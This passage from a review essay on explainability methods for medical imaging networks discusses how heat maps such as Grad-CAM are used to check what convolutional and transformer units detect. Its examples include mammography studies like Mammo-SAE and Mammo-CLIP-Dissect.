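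Applied work still relies mostly on convolutional networks and on heat maps that explain a prediction. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies, of which 47 described an explanation method. Of those 47, 31 used Grad-CAM and five used attention maps. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanation methods in only 40 of 213 studies. Its table of 15 of these names the method for seven, all of which used convolutional networks. Four of the eight without a named method included a transformer.

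Many medical researchers don't use transformers, so these figures don't show that researchers exclude other layers on principle. *Mammo-CLIP-Dissect* says that it studies convolutional networks because they are the most common in mammography, and that its method can be extended to transformers. It names units without maps but examines only three convolutional layers.

Some researchers adapt their tools when a transformer works better. In *Explainable AI to unveil cellular autophagy dynamics*, a study of cell images, a vision transformer was the most accurate model, so the team modified Grad-CAM and two related methods to explain it. They took the map from an earlier point in the network to avoid zero gradients.

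### What the restriction is good for

The best argument for studying only layers with maps is that other people can check the results. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* notes that researchers can compare heat maps with the areas experts have marked as diseased. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, did this for features a sparse autoencoder learned from the last layer of a convolutional mammogram network. Nakka kept the top 5% of each feature's map, drew boxes around the active areas and compared them with boxes around real findings, counting an IoU of 0.25 or more as a match.

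After the network was trained further to find suspicious calcifications or masses, four of the ten features most active for masses had an average precision of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, and three scored zero. Another feature was active whether or not the image contained a suspicious calcification, and its map marked a background region. This suggests that the network partly relied on something irrelevant.

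The boxes also help to check Nakka's reading of the maps. Nakka writes that the calcification features match the marked regions better than the mass features do, but the calcification features score lower on average (0.11, compared with 0.17 for the mass features). This may be because 5% of an image is much larger than a small group of calcifications, so even a well-placed map can fail the test.

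A unit's name is harder to check without a map of where in the image the unit responds. *Mammo-CLIP-Dissect* presents one unit as an implant detector because four of its five most activating images show breast implants. But half of the 84 images in that test show implants, so a unit that responded at random would do at least as well about 18% of the time. In a layer of 2,048 such units, more than 300 would do so. Four of the unit's five best-matching phrases also mention implants, which adds some support. A map would be more convincing because it could show whether the activity lies on the implant.

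Maps also make a unit easier to show to experts, as Wu and colleagues did with their radiologists, and they allow fair comparisons between similar layers of convolutional networks. But these benefits come from having a good map, which many transformer units also have. Limiting a study to late convolutional layers is reasonable if its claims are limited in the same way. For example, the study can show that those layers contain a unit for calcifications, but the lack of a unit for breast density there wouldn't show that the network ignores density.
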